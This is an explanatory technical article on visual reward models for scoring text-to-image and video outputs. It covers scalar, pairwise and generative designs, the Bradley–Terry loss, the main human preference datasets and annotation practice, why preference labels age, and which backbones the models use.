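# Reward models for scoring text-to-image and video outputs: scalar, pairwise and generative designs

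## What is a visual reward model, and what are the three designs?

A visual reward model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image or video made from it by a generator (a text-to-image or text-to-video model), and estimates how much people would like the result. Asking people directly is slow and expensive, and a developer may want a judgement on every image a generator produces over weeks of training. So researchers collect human judgements on a limited set of outputs, train a model to predict them, and use that model to judge new outputs.

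The literature usually sorts visual reward models into three designs. A scalar model assigns a number to one output. A pairwise model compares two outputs. A generative model is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images or video frames. Its judgement comes from the words it produces or the probabilities it gives to words. These labels overlap, since a model can be both pairwise and generative.

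### From noise to pixels

Most current generators have three parts. In Alibaba's image generator Qwen-Image-2.0 (Qwen Team, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026), a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A large transformer, the denoiser, then generates the image in a latent space, a compressed representation of the image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) translates between that space and pixels. The VAE shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position, so a 1024 by 1024 image with more than three million colour values becomes a 64 by 64 grid holding about 262,000 numbers.

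Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the training recipe, which goes by the name of flow matching. Take the clean latent x₀ of a training image, draw random noise ε of the same size, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and mix them:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean latent, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The velocity, ε − x₀, is the direction from the clean latent to the noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the time and the encoded prompt, and predicts this velocity. The training loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true velocities.

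Generation runs the same path backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps towards t = 0, each time moving against the predicted velocity. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 such steps, and a faster version that the team distilled from it needs 4. The VAE decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Older diffusion models follow the same plan with a different noising formula and a different target for the network, as Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, set out side by side. (Their target has the unlucky name "score function". It has nothing to do with the scores of a reward model.)

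This loss doesn't measure human preferences. Its target is always the velocity for an image in the training set, so a badly framed snapshot counts as much as a good photograph. A network that fits its data perfectly will reproduce the data's faults as often as they occur there. Xu and colleagues find a persistent gap between what such training produces and what people want in composition, texture and faithfulness to the prompt. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that denoising and flow-matching objectives model the data but not preferences. A reward model can help a developer change the data, change the objective, or choose among the outputs of an unchanged generator.

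### What a score is for

Choosing among outputs is the simplest use. In best-of-n selection the generator makes n candidates for one prompt c, the reward model r scores each, and the user receives the winner:

x\* = the xᵢ with the highest r(xᵢ, c), for i = 1, …, n

Best-of-n selection changes no weights, but it requires n generations instead of one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested it with several reward models on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. With 50 candidates per prompt from the one-step generator SD-Turbo, selection by their own reward model reached 64.5% accuracy, against 62.4% for the next-best reward model. With the stronger generator FLUX.1-Schnell, the figures were 78.1% and 75.7%. Each comparison used the same generator,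 so the differences of about two points come from better selection.

The same scores can rank generators. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) runs several generators on a prompt for a few rounds, averages the scores of each, and keeps the generator with the highest average. It then samples batches from that generator and looks for the best single image.

Data filtering applies scores before training starts. The pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.0 discards image–caption pairs with low similarity under CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. At higher resolutions, a further filter keeps the images with better aesthetics. These are simple scorers, but a full preference model can also filter data. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from 800,000 generated film posters, six per prompt, scored them with HPSv3, and kept the 30,000 prompts on which repeated rankings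 agreed best.

The most ambitious use of a reward model is to train the generator on its score. Training usually aims to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Policy-gradient methods use only the score values and make higher-scoring samples more likely, while reward backpropagation uses the derivative of the score with respect to the image, which only some reward model designs can provide. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0 with a policy-gradient method followed by a distillation step, and its rating in an arena of human votes rose by 78 Elo points to 1193. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 61% of head-to-head votes against the version before this training. Training is also the most demanding use of a reward model, because the generator can drift towards whatever the score overrates, a failure known as reward hacking.

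### Two questions behind three labels

The terms "scalar", "pairwise" and "generative" combine two distinctions. The first is how many outputs the model takes at once when someone uses it. A pointwise model takes one, and a pairwise model takes two. The second is the form in which the model gives its judgement. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) sorts multimodal reward models along two such axes, with a scalar head and generated text as the options on the second. A third option belongs between these, which makes three kinds of readout.

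A **head** is a small output layer on top of the network that converts its internal representation into a number. In HPSv3, a VLM processes the prompt and one image, and a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) maps the result to a score. Some earlier scalar models have no head and instead measure the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the image. They belong in the same group because they also produce a number without generating text. A head can also compare two images. In *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the VLM forms one joint representation of the prompt and both images, and an MLP converts it into a single comparison value, without scoring each image separately.

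In the **token probability** design, the VLM keeps its ordinary output layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score is computed from those probabilities, not from a sampled answer. The reward models of Xu and colleagues rate one image on a scale from 1 to 5 and average the five grades, weighted by their probabilities. If grade 3 has probability 0.1, grade 4 has 0.6 and grade 5 has 0.3, the score is 4.2. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to two images. The VLM is prompted to judge whether image 2 is better than image 1, and the reward is the probability of the token "yes".

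**Written text.** The VLM writes its answer, often after some reasoning, and a program extracts the grade or verdict. To score one image, the Thinking Reward Model of Bai and colleagues writes a checklist suited to the case, marks each item yes or no, and ends with a score. For two images, the answer can be as short as "Image 1 is better than Image 2". *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) converts existing preference data to this format and shuffles the order of the images. UnifiedReward-Think, one of the models Su and colleagues tested, reasons at length about both images before it gives a verdict.

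| Readout | One output at a time (pointwise) | Two outputs together (pairwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | HPSv3, from Ma and colleagues | DyCoRM, from Qian and colleagues |
| Token probability | The 1-to-5 graders of Xu and colleagues | RewardDance, from Wu and colleagues |
| Written text | Thinking Reward Model, from Bai and colleagues | UnifiedReward-Think, tested by Su and colleagues |

On this grid, "scalar" refers only to the pointwise model with a head, "pairwise" to the whole right-hand column, and "generative" to the two lower rows in both columns. Papers use these terms more loosely. Su and colleagues reserve "generative" for judgements in natural language and treat token probabilities as an intermediate case. Lai and colleagues list RewardDance as both pointwise and pairwise, while Bai and colleagues list it only as pairwise. The confusion is understandable because Wu and colleagues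 built both a pairwise model and a lighter pointwise variant that needs no reference image.

Training determines how many outputs a reward model can judge at once, and rewording the prompt does not easily change that. Su and colleagues prompted UnifiedReward-Think, which had learned only from side-by-side comparisons of two images, to rate images one at a time. Its ratings agreed with human choices on 53.6% of the test pairs in ImageRewardDB, a standard preference dataset, where guessing gives 50% and plain CLIP reaches 57.1%.

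### The Bradley–Terry model

Much of the human data behind these models consists of comparisons: for this prompt, people liked image A better than image B. A model that scores single images needs some way to learn numbers from such verdicts, and nearly everyone uses an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two:

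P(A preferred to B, given prompt c) = σ( r(A, c) − r(B, c) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) = 0.73, the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a pair in which people preferred x_w (the winner) to x_l (the loser), the loss is the negative log-likelihood

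L = −log σ( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) )

averaged over the dataset. In the example, if people did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. If they preferred B, the model had given that outcome only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. The push on the weights differs too: its strength is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, which makes it 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs in the wrong order therefore drive most of the learning.

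Adding 10 to both scores does not change the loss, because the difference between 11.2 and 10.2 is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because every comparison takes place within one prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this in general form. Scores learned this way are therefore relative. A score of 1.2 does not mean "good", and the loss provides no basis for saying that an image with 1.2 on one prompt is better than an image with 0.9 on another.

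This is harmless for several of the uses above. Best-of-n selection compares candidates for one prompt, so the constant cancels. It also cancels in the policy-gradient method of Xu and colleagues, which subtracts the average score of a group of images made from the same prompt. It does not cancel in a data filter that applies one fixed cut-off to all prompts. Su and colleagues recommend pointwise models for thresholding because they give "absolute quality assessments". The assessments are absolute in that no second image has to be present, but the comparisons don't fix the zero point. In practice one network with shared weights scores every prompt, which probably limits how much the offsets vary. The training data can also link the scores of different prompts. Su and colleagues add pairs that hold the image fixed and contrast a correct caption with a wrong one, and a prompt-dependent constant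 doesn't cancel on these pairs.

This assumption limits which preferences the model can represent. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score differences are 1 and 1, so the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C. If people actually prefer C to A, no set of scores fits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce all the preferences if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and that such scores are unique up to an additive constant. Practitioners fit the model whether or not this condition holds.

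The Bradley–Terry loss also keeps falling as the score difference grows, even when the order is already right. It is 0.31 at a difference of 1 and 0.05 at a difference of 3. Bai and colleagues found that a reward of this kind pushed a VLM's grades for preferred images towards the top of the scale and its grades for rejected images towards the bottom. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoid the Bradley–Terry loss for a similar reason and train their model to match the size of the gap between two human ratings.

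### Trained on pairs, used on one image

Most scalar models are trained on pairs of outputs but score one output at a time. HPSv3 is a typical example. Ma and colleagues collected 1.17 million comparisons to train it, but the network scores each image in a pair separately, and only the loss compares the two scores. After training, the model no longer needs a second image. The Bradley–Terry assumption permits this because, as Su and colleagues point out, it supposes that a preference depends on the merits of each image alone and not on any interaction between them. Pointwise models like these are the dominant kind, according to Lai and colleagues, so a model described as "trained on pairwise preferences" does not necessarily compare outputs when in use.

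Specialists use "pairwise" and "pointwise" in opposite senses. Xu and colleagues call training "pairwise" when the VLM scores two images separately and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores. Qian and colleagues call the same loss, with an allowance for ties, "pointwise". Their findings about which kind is better can both be true, because they tested different changes. Xu and colleagues kept a model that scores one image at a time and changed the labels from comparisons to grades on a five-point scale. They report that "pointwise" worked better, in that generators trained against it made images with finer texture and fewer artefacts, though their evidence is sample pictures without measurements. Qian and colleagues kept the comparison labels and changed how many images the model takes in. They report that "pairwise" worked consistently better on their benchmark.

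## What human judgements are these models trained on?

Most public training data for visual reward models consists of comparisons between images made from the same prompt, and four datasets dominate. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ImageRewardDB, which contains image rankings by paid, trained annotators. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a purpose-built web app to log the choices of people generating images for their own purposes. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPD v2, which covers more generators, and Ma and colleagues later extended it into HPDv3 for HPSv3.

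| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Source of images | Who judged | Their task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts | DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | Annotators from a labelling company | Grade each image, then rank four to nine of them |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 583,747 training pairs, 37,523 prompts | Users of the app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants | The same users | Pick one of two images, or declare a tie |
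| HPD v2 (2023) | 798,090 comparisons, 433,760 images | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, COCO captions | Nine generators, including DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, plus COCO photographs | 50 contract labellers and 7 checkers | Rank a group of images |
| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million comparisons, 1.08 million images | HPD v2, JourneyDB, Midjourney users, AI captions of photographs | 16 generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to FLUX.1-dev, plus 57,759 good photographs | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | Pick one of two images |

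DiffusionDB and JourneyDB are collections of prompts that real users wrote for image generators. COCO is a set of captioned everyday photographs.

Papers report dataset sizes inconsistently. The abstract of the HPD v2 paper gives 433,760 "pairs of images", but that figure counts single images. The training set has 107,515 groups of four images. Ranking each group gives six pairwise comparisons, for a total of 645,090, and the test set adds another 153,000. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues mention a newer version with more than a million examples, while *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs for that version.

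HPDv3 causes the most confusion because published figures for HPSv3's training data differ. Su and colleagues give 1.2 million pairs in one place and 1.3 million in another. Ma and colleagues report 1.52 million in their supplement: 652,000 new comparisons, 150,000 choices by Midjourney users, 250,000 pairs from HPD v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageRewardDB. By that count, nearly half of the training pairs come from older datasets.

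Academic work still depends on the three datasets from 2023, although they record judgements of generators that few people would now choose to use. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) describes Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the HPD series as the primary source of supervision for aligning image generators. Developers have moved to newer data, much of it private. The two Alibaba teams behind Z-Reward and Qwen-Image-2.0-RL commissioned their own grades. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained on about five million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare more than 100 recent generators.

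Newer open datasets include DyCoDataset-20K, from Qian and colleagues, which has 23,378 pairs. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) uses two more, Open-image-preferences and Rapidata, which compare images from FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. Neither includes images from FLUX.2, the generator that Ban and colleagues were already training. There are separate datasets for video, such as the 182,000 comparisons used to train the reward model VideoReward.

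### From side-by-side choices to checklists

The simplest format is a choice between two images. In the Pick-a-Pic app, the user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues tried three versions: four images without ties, two without ties, and two with ties. The last gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Ties are also useful for training the reward model, because they can be treated as a 50% chance for each image.

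**Ranking** yields more comparisons per session, because an order over k images settles up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The ImageRewardDB annotators dragged four to nine images into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. Nine images make 36 pairs, of which at least four must be ties, so one ranking yields up to 32 comparisons, though these are not independent judgements. A single ranking also can't record cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which a Bradley–Terry model can't represent either.

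Whatever the format, the label depends on what annotators are told to value. Under the ImageReward guidelines, a less toxic image should beat a more faithful one. HPDv3 instructs annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics together, and not to consider only the match between text and image. For their comparison data, Xu, Gao and colleagues set a strict order, with consistency with the prompt first, then structural distortion, then texture, and finally aesthetic appeal. A beautiful image that leaves out a requested object could therefore win under the HPDv3 instructions, but must lose to a more faithful one under this order. Qian and colleagues have annotators write about four criteria for each pair instead of following a fixed order, then compare the images on each criterion and finally overall.

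For **rubric scores**, annotators grade each image against written descriptions of what a 1, a 3 or a 5 looks like. Unlike comparisons, these scores show how good each image is. The label "A is better than B" is the same whether both images are excellent or both are poor, while grades of 2 and 1.5 show that both are poor. Xu and colleagues attribute the better results they got from grades to this extra information. However, all annotators have to share one scale, which takes a good deal of organisation.

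**Yes/no checklists** split the judgement into small factual questions. In the system of Ban and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reads each prompt and writes the questions, an average of 18 per prompt and about 182,000 for 10,000 prompts. The questions form a tree, so if the image contains no dog, a question about the dog's colour automatically counts as a "no". A VLM answers the questions for each generated image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. No person judges the image. Ban and colleagues added checklists because even millions of votes give little information about whether every requested object is present.

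### How Z-Reward's annotators arrive at a score

For Z-Reward's data, Jin and colleagues took prompts from rewritten captions, real users, and concepts that a language model expanded into full prompts. Annotators use a shared scale to grade every image on text–image alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The rubric describes five levels, but annotators may use half points, so there are nine possible scores from 1.0 to 5.0. A 4 means one or two subtle defects, and a 3 means more obvious errors in the main subject or a clearly visible loss of quality.

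Annotators could disagree about what counts as subtle in such descriptions, so the annotation document shows 15 to 20 graded example images for each level of each dimension. Annotators look for the examples that the new image most resembles. The team keeps revising the document, adding unusual cases as they appear and replacing weak examples with more typical ones.

Scoring then takes three steps:

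1. The annotator grades each candidate image on its own, using the rubric and the examples.
2. The annotator compares images that have the same prompt and landed on the same level. If one is visibly better or worse, its score moves by half a point.
3. A quality-control annotator reviews the result. The training set admits work only from annotators whose audited accuracy is above a fixed threshold.

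Suppose an annotator gives two pictures of a cyclist each a 4 for realism, then compares them side by side and notices that the hands in one look more natural. The annotator can raise that picture's score to 4.5 to record a difference they might have missed when looking at either image alone.

The reward model has to reproduce these scores with much less to go on. Four dimensions, five levels and 15 examples make 300 reference images. A VLM converts each image into tokens, and at roughly 1,024 tokens per image the examples alone would take up

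4 × 5 × 15 × 1,024 = 307,200 tokens

before any written instructions. Jin and colleagues consider this too long to put in front of the model each time it scores something, so the model has to absorb the scale during training.

The other mismatch comes from the half-point adjustment. The annotator saw the rival images, which a pointwise model never does. The cyclist image with the better hands might have stayed at 4 if its rival had been worse and landed on another level. Part of the score thus depends on the other images, and a model can't infer that part from one image alone. To address this, Jin and colleagues train on the differences between scores for the same prompt as well as on the scores themselves.

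### When annotators disagree

People often disagree when judging generated images. Two ImageRewardDB annotators gave the same verdict on 65.3% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers who wrote the guidelines agreed with each other on 71.2%.

How much people agree depends heavily on which images they compare. Wu, Hao and colleagues had ten people judge each group of images in the HPD v2 test set. Agreement was 93.1% when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% when they compared it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of how careful the annotators were. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, and take the difference as a sign that HPDv3 is better constructed. Some of the difference may come from a wider range of quality,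 since HPDv3 adds fine photographs and FLUX.1 images to the output of very old generators. The 59.9% is also hard to reconcile with the HPD v2 paper, where no pairing of sources falls below 61%, so the two teams probably measured agreement differently.

The usual remedy is to discard contested pairs. Ma and colleagues used newly annotated pairs for training only if confidence in the verdict exceeded 95%, and Qian and colleagues keep a label only if more than 70% of annotators agree. This removes close calls along with mistakes, so the training data contains few close calls. Yet when a reward model ranks eight images from one good generator, most of the comparisons are close.

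Discarding also treats disagreement as error, although some of it reflects differences in taste. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess which image a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen. The guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. They saw the prompt but did not know what the user had hoped to see. Annotators for ImageRewardDB and HPD v2 don't know this either, because they rank images for strangers' prompts.

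Ordinary reward models give an image the same score for every user. If 60% of people prefer the warmer of two images, a well-fitted model scores it slightly higher, and best-of-n selection then always picks it, even for the 40% who prefer the other image. Two recent projects model individual people instead. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the anonymous user labels in Pick-a-Pic to collect the histories of the 631 most active users, and tests predictions on 50 held-out choices from each. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset of ratings linked to individual users. In one of its tests, the model receives 5 to 15 ratings from a new user and predicts the rest.

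Every team also screens for careless judgements. Pick-a-Pic required a Gmail or Discord login, capped the number of judgements per user and banned people who voted implausibly fast. Its examples are still unevenly spread across prompts. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times account for 34.9% of examples. Kirstain and colleagues compensate by giving frequent prompts less weight in training.

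For HPD v2, applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. HPDv3 applicants had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs, which a person guessing at random would do about 0.6% of the time. Ban and colleagues filtered out careless voters and poor prompts before training on the Arena data.

### Labels from other AI models

Human annotation is expensive, so developers increasingly use other models to do part of it. *Seeing Through Preferences* describes two common methods. In one, a VLM simulates a person's choice between two images. In the other, the developer generates a large pool of candidates and ranks them with an automated scorer. Lai and colleagues collected AI preferences for posters to save on human annotation. HPSv3 learned from human choices throughout, but a model helped select some of them. Ma and colleagues trained a filter on a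 small hand-checked set and used it to choose which HPD v2 pairs to keep.

Few papers check model-generated labels against human judgement. Ban and colleagues did so for one step, in which Gemini classes prompts as strict, neutral or open according to how much freedom they leave the generator. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with Gemini on 77.8%. On whether a prompt is strict, the only distinction their system uses, agreement was 89.5%. If a VLM overlooks extra fingers, a reward model can't learn to penalise them from that VLM's labels, however many are added.

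In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) create preference pairs without human or AI judges. They take a professional photograph, find its most eye-catching region and repaint that region with an old generator, which usually makes it worse. They label the original as the winner and the repainted copy as the loser. Training generators directly on 512 such pairs, without a reward model, gave results competitive with training on human preferences. The evidence comes mostly from automated metrics, so it is weaker than a human comparison would be.

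### Why preference data ages

A preference label marks the better of two images, both made by generators available at the time. Chen and colleagues show winning images from Pick-a-Pic with garbled details and unnatural colours. These images won because the alternatives were worse. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to rank bad images against each other, but gets little training in telling good images from very good ones.

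The differences that decide a comparison have also changed. About 21% of the ImageRewardDB images had body defects, such as distorted or duplicated limbs, so an image could often win just by avoiding gross errors. Xu, Gao and colleagues note that images from current high-quality models are usually faithful and free of distortion, so the choice depends on texture and aesthetic appeal. HPSv3's scores reflect the improvement in generators, averaging −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 10.43 for FLUX.1-dev on one set of prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large means the newer model would almost certainly win.

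The best evidence that the older datasets have aged comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained the HPSv3 network separately on each of them. The table gives the share of human choices that each version predicted correctly.

| Training data | Test: ImageRewardDB | Test: Pick-a-Pic | Test: HPD v2 | Test: HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
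| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| Full HPSv3 mix | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

On the old tests, the full mix beats the matching old dataset by only one to three points, but on the HPDv3 test it beats the best old dataset by ten. The network is the same in every row, so the difference comes from the data. Age explains only part of the ten-point gap, because the full mix is also larger and only the full-mix model was trained on data collected in the same way as the HPDv3 test. Still, old labels do not prepare a model well for newer images, and HPDv3 will also become outdated.

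### When the prettier image is also the correct one

Even newer and cleaner comparisons don't record why people preferred an image. Suppose the prompt asks for three apples beside a blue bowl. One image shows exactly that in attractive light, while the other shows four apples and looks flat and smeared. Everyone prefers the first, but a reward model could rank the pair correctly either by counting the apples or just by favouring attractive light, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

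Su and colleagues argue that ordinary preference data is full of such pairs, because images from the same prompt tend to differ in style, defects and correctness at once. Judging light is easier than counting, so a model can reach high accuracy while learning little about whether the image matches the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed early on that PickScore, the model they trained on Pick-a-Pic, often chose a more attractive image than plain CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. HPSv3 was trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as ImageRewardDB contains, and Su and colleagues found that it is worse at image understanding than the VLM it started from.

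The training data needs examples where beauty and correctness differ, such as a beautiful image that doesn't match its caption. Su and colleagues create them by keeping the image fixed and changing the caption. Grading the two separately also helps. Under Z-Reward's rubric, a beautiful picture with the wrong number of apples gets a high score for aesthetics and a low one for alignment, so good lighting can't make up for the wrong count.

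## How does a scalar model turn an image into a number?

A scalar reward model has two parts. A large pretrained network, called the backbone, converts the prompt and the image into vectors, and a much smaller final step converts those vectors into one number. Developers start with a backbone that already relates pictures to language and adjust it on human preferences.

The backbones differ mainly in how early they combine the prompt with the image. To check that an image shows three apples, for example, a model has to relate the word "three" to a particular part of the picture, which is much harder in some architectures than in others.

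### PickScore and HPSv2: similarity as a score

PickScore and HPSv2, both from 2023, are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which contains two separate networks. A text encoder turns the prompt c into a vector, and an image encoder turns the image x into a vector of the same length. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, multiplied by a constant:

s(x, c) = T × ( E_text(c) · E_image(x) )

When both vectors have length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between −1 and 1. T is a single learned number, the temperature. (Wu, Hao and colleagues divide by a temperature τ instead, which comes to the same thing with T = 1/τ.)

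The constant matters because the similarities for one prompt lie very close together. Suppose two images have similarities of 0.275 and 0.265. Without the constant, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first image barely more than a 50% chance of being preferred. With T = 100, the difference grows from 0.01 to 1, and the chance rises to 73%. Published HPSv2 scores are similarities times 100. On animation prompts, they range from 23.3 for GLIDE, an old and very weak generator, to 28.2 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best on that list. That is a difference of only about 0.05 in cosine similarity.

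For training, Kirstain and colleagues pass the two scores through a softmax, which gives image 1 the probability

exp(s₁) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) )

They then minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, from the user's verdict. The verdict is [1, 0], [0, 1], or [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s₁) turns it into σ(s₁ − s₂), so for a clear verdict this is the Bradley–Terry loss. HPSv2 uses the same loss. Ma and colleagues derive the equivalence in their supplement. Their final result, log(1 + exp(r_l − r_w)), is correct, but the sigmoid in their intermediate steps has the two scores in the wrong order.

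Both training runs lasted only 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, or 512,000 pairs each, less than one pass over either dataset. PickScore trained in under an hour on eight A100 GPUs. Wu, Hao and colleagues updated only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder, a common precaution when fine-tuning on limited data.

A score based on similarity to a prompt can also reflect how attractive an image is. Su and colleagues define the image-only part of any reward as its average over all prompts. For a CLIP-style model, this average is T × (m · E_image(x)), where m is the mean of all the text vectors. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the scores of attractive images on every prompt by moving their vectors towards m. The rest of the score, which depends on how the prompt's vector differs from m, measures how well the image matches the prompt. The loss depends only on the sum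 of the two parts, so it doesn't stop the first from outweighing the second. That would explain why PickScore sometimes chooses the prettier image over the more faithful one.

The two encoders also work separately. The image encoder produces its vector without the prompt, so that vector has to include everything a prompt might mention. "A dog left of a cat" and "a cat left of a dog" contain the same words, and an encoder that mostly records which objects are present will give them nearly the same vector, which is called the bag-of-words effect. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 50%, Su and colleagues measured accuracies of 48.9% to 50.6% for CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.

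### ImageReward: features that meet before the score

ImageReward also dates from 2023, but Xu, Liu and colleagues built it on BLIP, a different pretrained image–text model. ImageReward extracts features from the image and the text and combines them with cross-attention, in which each position in one set of features takes a weighted average over the other set. A small MLP then converts the combined representation into a score. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained the model with a Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs from each ranking.

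The prompt can thus affect which parts of the image count towards the score, which is impossible once the prompt and image have each been reduced to one vector. Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the two backbones on their own data. With rankings for about 8,000 prompts, the CLIP version predicted 63.0% of human choices and the BLIP version 65.1%. With only 1,000 prompts, the BLIP version reached 63.1%. Even with BLIP, ImageReward scored 52.0% on WhatsUp's test of spatial relations, close to guessing. Its training pairs seldom required an understanding of spatial relations, for the reasons in the previous section.

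Overfitting was the main difficulty. The model converged quickly and then got worse at predicting preferences, so the team froze some of the backbone's layers and carefully tuned the learning rate and batch size.

Later papers often describe ImageReward as a CLIP model. For example, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with PickScore and HPSv2 as "CLIP-based", although it mentions BLIP in the accompanying text. The label is harmless as shorthand for "small models from 2023", but it obscures the fact that ImageReward has cross-attention and an output network, which PickScore lacks.

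### A vision-language model with a new output layer

Most newer scalar models use a VLM as the backbone. The conversion from image to number then works like this:

1. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into tokens, which are vectors of the same kind as the VLM uses for words.
2. The image tokens and the prompt's tokens form a single sequence.
3. The transformer passes the sequence through dozens of layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it.
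4. The vector at the last position after the final layer, the final hidden state h, can therefore draw on the whole image and the whole prompt.
5. A head converts h into the score. The simplest head is linear: r = w · h + b.

In ordinary use, the VLM multiplies h by a large matrix to get one number for every token in its vocabulary. A linear head replaces that matrix with a single row of weights. It adds only a few thousand parameters to a network with billions, so nearly all of the model's ability to judge images has to come from the backbone. Some models use a small MLP instead, or take h from a different position. VideoReward, for instance, scores visual quality from a special token placed before the prompt, so the prompt can't affect that score.

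A VLM is not automatically a better backbone than CLIP. Ma and colleagues trained several versions of their model under the same conditions and reported the share of human choices that each predicted:

| Backbone | Loss | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | – | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Uncertainty-aware | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
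| Qwen2-VL-7B | Bradley–Terry | 66.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Uncertainty-aware | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The two-billion-parameter VLM did worse than CLIP on three of the four tests. The seven-billion-parameter VLM beat CLIP on all four, by ten points or more on HPDv3. So the size of the VLM matters at least as much as the switch from CLIP. The choice of loss, which differs between the last two rows, matters much less.

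### Which backbone does HPSv3 use?

HPSv3's backbone is Qwen2-VL-7B, though sources disagree. Ma and colleagues name Qwen2-VL-7B in their paper, and the configuration on their code page loads Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor that starts from HPSv3, also gives Qwen2-VL-7B. Su and colleagues instead name Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model. The confusion may come from the metadata on Ma and colleagues' model card, which lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That can't be right because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a text-only language model, and the instructions further down the same card name Qwen2-VL.

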